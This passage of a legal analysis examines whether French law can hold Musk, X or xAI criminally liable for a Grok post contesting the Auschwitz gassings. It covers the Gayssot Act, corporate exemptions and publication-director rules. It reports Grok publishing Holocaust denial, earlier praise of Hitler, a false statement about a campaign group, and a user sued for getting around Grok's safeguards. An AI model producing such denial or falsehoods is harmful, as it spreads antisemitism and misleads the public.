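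The prosecutors also asked the judges to summon the suspects and hear their observations or, if they fail to appear, to issue a warrant that would itself place them under formal investigation. Musk therefore could not block this step by staying away, as he did in April. A warrant would be unlikely to bring him to Paris while the United States refuses to cooperate, but it would make a trip to France risky. In August 2024, in a case led by the same cybercrime section, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed at Le Bourget airport near Paris.

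The Paris prosecutor's office words the denial offence as "contestation de crime contre l'humanité, facilitée par l'intelligence artificielle Grok" (denial of a crime against humanity, facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok). The February list named the offence without mentioning Grok. The longer wording presents Grok as the means of the denial but doesn't identify who committed it. Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026) describes the allegation as complicity in denying crimes against humanity. The prosecutors may mean something similar, but both of their lists use "complicity" only for the child abuse images.

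They have also not said which offences they attribute to which suspect. Yaccarino ran X from May 2023 to July 2025, so she had left about four months before Grok wrote about Auschwitz. She could have questions to answer about the algorithm, but it is hard to see how she could be responsible for the post.

Arab News also introduces its report with the premature claim that the case "sets a precedent" and that AI outputs may now carry the same legal weight as human actions. A prosecutor's request creates no precedent, and no judge is known to have ruled on whether Grok's post was an offence or whose offence it was.

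The latest detailed account of the case, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026), is from 28 August 2026. It profiles Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, and appeared shortly before her book *Cybercombattante*. According to Noude, Brousse calls in the book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, which suggests that the judges had not granted the request when she wrote it. Noude mentions no ruling or appeal. But French judicial investigations are confidential, so the judges could have issued a warrant or sent new requests abroad without the public knowing.

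### Is the case political?

X called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025 and accused the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. After the February search, it called the raid "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and denied any wrongdoing. Musk called the search a "political attack". The July objections came four months before the Auschwitz post, and the February statements that Hendrix quotes do not mention it.

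There are some grounds for suspicion. Bothorel belongs to the president's party, and members of the government reported the Auschwitz post. French prosecutors work in a hierarchy under the justice minister, although since 2013 the law has barred the minister from giving instructions in individual cases. LDH is openly hostile to the company. In *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026), a statement welcoming the search, it calls X a far-right platform and urges politicians and the media to leave it en masse. The prosecutor's office stopped posting on X on the day of the search.

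Noude reports that Brousse's book recounts her showdown with Musk, and quotes her as writing that she has far more to lose than to gain. That may well be true, but a prosecutor who publishes her side of an open case could make it easier for X to present the investigation as a personal campaign.

In February the prosecutors called their approach "constructive" and said they aimed to ensure that X complies with French law insofar as it operates in France. In May they again mentioned compliance, and also protecting victims, but no longer called their approach constructive. The Justice Department's complaint about regulating through prosecution has some force, because getting a platform to change its practices is usually a regulator's job. But neither Arcom nor the Commission is known to have done more about the Auschwitz post than contact X.

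Even if X could prove a political motive, that would not settle whether the post was a crime. France outlawed Holocaust denial in 1990, before X or Grok existed, and article 40 requires ministers to report suspected crimes whoever owns the platform. Independent judges, rather than the prosecutors whom X accuses, now decide on formal investigation. If the judges grant the prosecutors' request, the case will be harder to dismiss as a political attack.

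## Can French law hold anyone responsible for what a chatbot says?

Grok's Auschwitz post probably fits France's legal definition of Holocaust denial. But French law punishes people who deny the Holocaust, and no person wrote the post. The three companies on the prosecutors' list are almost certainly exempt from criminal liability for this offence. Musk is the most plausible defendant, and the case against him may depend on a rule written for broadcasting.

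### What the Gayssot Act punishes

The Gayssot Act of 1990 added article 24 bis to the press law of 1881. The article, as given in Legifrance's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse* (2018), makes it an offence to publicly contest the existence of crimes against humanity as the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal defined them. It covers crimes committed by members of an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal, or by a person whom a French or international court convicted of such crimes. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

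The gassings at Auschwitz are clearly covered, because the SS ran the camp and the tribunal declared the SS criminal. The post was also public, since the press law covers any electronic communication to the public and Grok answered in an open thread.

A defence that Grok only discussed ventilation and cyanide, and never wrote that the Nazis did not murder Jews, would probably fail. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016) explains that the offence covers implicit denial and gross minimisation as well as explicit denial. French courts have convicted people who denied the Holocaust by insinuation or by pretending to have doubts. In *Pourvoi n° 22-83.959* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, overturned an acquittal and held that trial judges must assess what the disputed words mean, using outside context if necessary. Here the context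 is a thread of Holocaust myths, and Grok also complained about laws against "questioning", both of which make an innocent reading harder.

A government bill would replace "contested" in article 24 bis with "denied, minimised or trivialised in an outrageous way". The Conseil d'Etat, the government's legal adviser, considers in its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la lutte contre le racisme* (2026) that this would write existing case law into the statute. The change would therefore make little difference to a post like Grok's.

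### The free-speech objection

The main objection to the Gayssot Act is that a state should not use criminal law to settle historical questions. Historians routinely revise one another's work, and a law that protects one tribunal's findings could deter honest researchers as well as deniers. Critics also complained that the Act was selective. A justice minister confirmed in a written answer to a member of the Assemblée nationale that article 24 bis did not cover denial of the Armenian genocide. In 2017 Parliament added a second paragraph to the article for other genocides and crimes against humanity, but it applies only if a French or international court has convicted someone of the crime being denied.

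Vincent Reynouard, a French Holocaust denier, took both complaints to the Constitutional Council, which rejected them on 8 January 2016. The Council reasoned that denying these crimes is in itself an incitement to racism and antisemitism, and that the law does not restrict historical debate. It also accepted that parliament could treat these crimes differently from others, partly because some of them took place in France.

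The European Court of Human Rights had already gone further in *Garaudy v. France* (2003). French courts had convicted Roger Garaudy, a philosopher, over a book that disputed the Holocaust. The European court refused to hear his free-speech complaint on the merits, because the European Convention on Human Rights does not protect people who use its freedoms to attack its values. But in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), it found that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's freedom of expression by convicting him for denying the Armenian genocide.

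After these rulings, a defendant is unlikely to win by attacking the Gayssot Act itself. But Reynouard and Garaudy had made their own statements, and neither ruling covers a manager who never saw what a chatbot posted. A chatbot's denial may spread antisemitism just as effectively, but that doesn't justify punishing such a manager.

### Why the companies are probably exempt

A 2004 reform made companies criminally liable for every offence unless a statute exempts them. Article 43-1 of the press law exempts them from liability for press offences, and article 93-4 of the 1982 broadcasting law does the same for electronic communication. The government acknowledges in its impact study (Sénat, *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine*, 2026) that companies escape liability even for particularly serious hate offences.

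The Bastia court of appeal acquitted an association called Mani Puliti under this exemption in 2018, according to a later ruling by the Cour de cassation. A French court therefore almost certainly could not convict X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp or xAI of Holocaust denial over the November post. The request to place them under formal investigation can still make sense, because the Paris prosecutor's office listed eight other offences.

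Article 8 of the bill would remove the exemption for Holocaust denial and a few other hate offences. A 2008 European Union decision requires member states to be able to hold companies liable for these offences, and the European Commission has been questioning France's compliance since 2020. A company could then be fined €225,000, five times the maximum for an individual, though that would be trivial for a company of xAI's size. A court could also make the company publicise the judgment and bar it from public subsidies for up to five years.

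The bill is not yet law. The Senate is due to debate it on 14 December 2026, according to Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme* (2026).

Article 8 probably could not be used against the companies behind Grok in pending cases, although the impact study claims that it would apply to such cases immediately. New rules of procedure can apply to old cases, but article 8 would make a new group of defendants punishable, which goes well beyond procedure. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which has constitutional force in France, forbids punishing anyone under a law passed after the offence. The study is also wrong that the government did not have to consult anyone on this article. The Conseil d'Etat notes that the government had to consult Arcom, and did.

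Lifting the exemption would not be enough even for future posts, because a company is criminally liable only if its governing bodies or representatives commit the offence on its behalf. A chatbot is neither, so prosecutors would still have to find a responsible human.

### The publication director and the "fixed" message

French press law assigns responsibility by ranking the people involved in a publication and treating the first available one as the main offender. For online communication, article 93-3 of the 1982 law starts with the publication director, who is legally answerable for what a service publishes. If the director is not liable, the author is next, then the producer, who set up the service. When prosecutors pursue the director, the author becomes an accomplice.

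The law is much harsher on publication directors than on other people. Individuals normally answer only for their own acts, according to a course from UNJF, a French online law school. An offence like Holocaust denial normally requires intent. But a publication director has a duty to check what is published, so a court can convict without proof that the director read the text.

One important condition is that the message was "fixed", or recorded, before it reached the public, because someone in charge of a live broadcast can't check a guest's words in advance.

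It is unclear whether Grok's reply was fixed in this sense. It seems to meet the condition literally, because the software finished the text before posting it. But the condition exists to give someone a chance to read the text before publication, and no one had that chance here. French courts have treated forum messages as not fixed when moderators check them only after publication, and an automated reply looks similar.

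Prosecutors could answer that a forum cannot control what its users write, whereas xAI built Grok and chose to let it publish without human review. It would be odd if a company could protect its director by removing that review. That is a good argument for changing the law, but judges must interpret criminal statutes strictly and may decide that parliament did not have this situation in mind.

If the reply was not fixed before publication, the next person who can be held liable is the author. Grok cannot be held liable because it is not a legal person. xAI's engineers built the model and wrote its instructions, but they did not write the sentences about Auschwitz, and there is no public evidence that anyone told Grok to deny the Holocaust.

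That leaves the producer. In 2011 the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that a website's creator cannot be criminally liable as producer solely because of a user's message they did not know about before it went online. Grok's posts come from the company's own software, so the ruling may not apply directly. Its reasoning, that the law must not automatically presume guilt, would still help a defendant.

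A producer who learns of an illegal message and leaves it up has a weaker defense. French courts convicted Julien Sanchez, a far-right politician, over hateful comments that others left on his Facebook wall and he did not promptly delete. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his rights in 2023. If judges took the same approach here, they would need to know who at xAI or X learned of the Auschwitz post while it was online, and what those people did about it.

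### Musk and Yaccarino

When a company publishes an online service, its legal representative is normally the publication director. Musk ran xAI in November 2025, so he is the obvious candidate if judges treat Grok's account as an xAI publication. The answer is less clear if they treat X as the publisher, because an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, provides X in the European Union, and the prosecutors have not asked the judges to place it under formal investigation. None of these roles seems to fit Yaccarino, who had already left X.

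Some French lawyers see a broader basis for pursuing managers. In *Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), Vincent Fauchoux of the law firm DDG writes that executives can be personally liable for offences that result from their decisions, omissions or organisational failures. He expects investigators to examine how much control senior management actually had over X's systems.

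That would matter for offences that punish a failure to act. It is less convincing for Holocaust denial, because running a company badly does not show that a manager intended to deny the genocide. Unless the special rule for publication directors applies, prosecutors need evidence of what Musk knew and intended.

LDH and SOS Racisme argue that the post was predictable. They say X's algorithm settings encourage hateful content and conspiracy theories, and that without moderation Grok was bound to give false and dangerous answers. They cite Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 as an earlier warning. Their argument has some technical basis if Grok learned partly from posts on X, although the groups don't mention training data in their statement.

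There is a good case that xAI should have been more careful, but French criminal law punishes carelessness only where a statute provides for it, and article 24 bis does not. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" would suggest that xAI tolerated a risk. A message showing that a manager knew Grok was denying the Holocaust and decided to leave the post up would be much stronger evidence.

### The user who asked

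If the user insinuated in the question to Grok that the gas chambers were only for disinfection, prosecutors could in principle treat the question as Holocaust denial. They would need its exact wording, which the press accounts do not give. To hold the user responsible for Grok's answer as well, they would probably have to show that the user deliberately used the chatbot to produce Holocaust denial.

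xAI has tried to make users answer for Grok's output in other cases. In July 2026 it sued one whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The Auschwitz exchange looks quite different. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the user bypassed a safeguard, and a leading question is something a public chatbot should be able to handle.

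### X as a host

X may argue that it merely hosted Grok's post. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for users' illegal content if it does not know about the content, or if it acts quickly after finding out. The post seems to have come down about a day after the Auschwitz Memorial publicly protested, and X could argue that this was quick enough.

This protection covers content that other people supply, but not when those people act under the host's control. X built Grok into the platform and belonged to the company that made it, so the defence looks weak. Even if the defence failed, prosecutors would have to prove an offence, and X Corp would still have the press-law exemption.

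The authorities also had limited powers to get the post removed quickly. The Conseil d'État explains that officials can demand that child sexual abuse images, terrorist content and a few other kinds of material be removed within 24 hours, but this power doesn't cover Holocaust denial. They could instead have asked a judge to order the post's removal.

The bill would add Holocaust denial to the 24-hour procedure when the violation is obvious and could seriously disturb public order. A host that ignored a request could face a fine of €150,000, or up to 2% of worldwide turnover if it is a company. This procedure would probably be more effective against a future Grok post than article 8, because officials would only have to decide whether the host removed the post in time, not who wrote it or what anyone intended.

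### What "facilitated by Grok" leaves open

Prosecutors used the word "facilitated" to describe the offence, which resembles the French penal code's definition of an accomplice and does not come from article 24 bis. The definition covers anyone who knowingly helps someone prepare or commit an offence. Grok cannot be an accomplice because it is not a person, but the people who run it could be.

Complicity also requires an offence for the accomplice to assist. Prosecutors may see the other users in the thread as the deniers and Grok's answer as support for their claims. They would then not need to show that a machine can commit denial, but they would have to identify illegal statements by those users and prove that someone at xAI or X knowingly helped them. Selling or operating a chatbot that anyone can misuse would hardly be enough.

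The prosecutors may also have used the word in a press release simply to explain Grok's role. Their formal request to the judges should be more precise, because under the press law such a request is void unless it identifies the disputed words and the legal provision.

### Has time run out?

Most press offences have a three-month time limit for prosecution. The limit for Holocaust denial is one year, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2024-1088 QPC* (2024). That period began when Grok published the post on 17 November 2025. Prosecutors opened the judicial investigation less than six months later, which restarted the one-year period, and further investigative steps can restart it again.

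In the Mani Puliti case, the Cour de cassation held that a prosecution step against someone who cannot be liable under the press law does not stop the limitation period from running. A case against the three companies alone might therefore have expired. The May 2026 request also names two individuals, and a judicial investigation covers the alleged facts as well as the named suspects, so the Auschwitz post can probably still be prosecuted. Other Grok posts from November 2025 may now be too old to prosecute if prosecutors did not include them.

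### What courts have said about chatbots

Courts elsewhere have begun to rule on false statements by chatbots, mostly in civil cases. In May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled this way partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it, which would be harder to argue about a public reply with a million views. Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (January 2026) still described liability for chatbots' output as a key unsettled issue.

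A German decision is closer to the French case. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court issued an injunction against xAI over Grok's false statement about how Campact, a campaign group, is funded. The court treated the post on Grok's account as the company's own statement. French prosecutors could use that reasoning to argue that xAI is more than a host. But the injunction only required xAI to stop repeating a falsehood, so the court did not have to find that anyone at the company had intended it.
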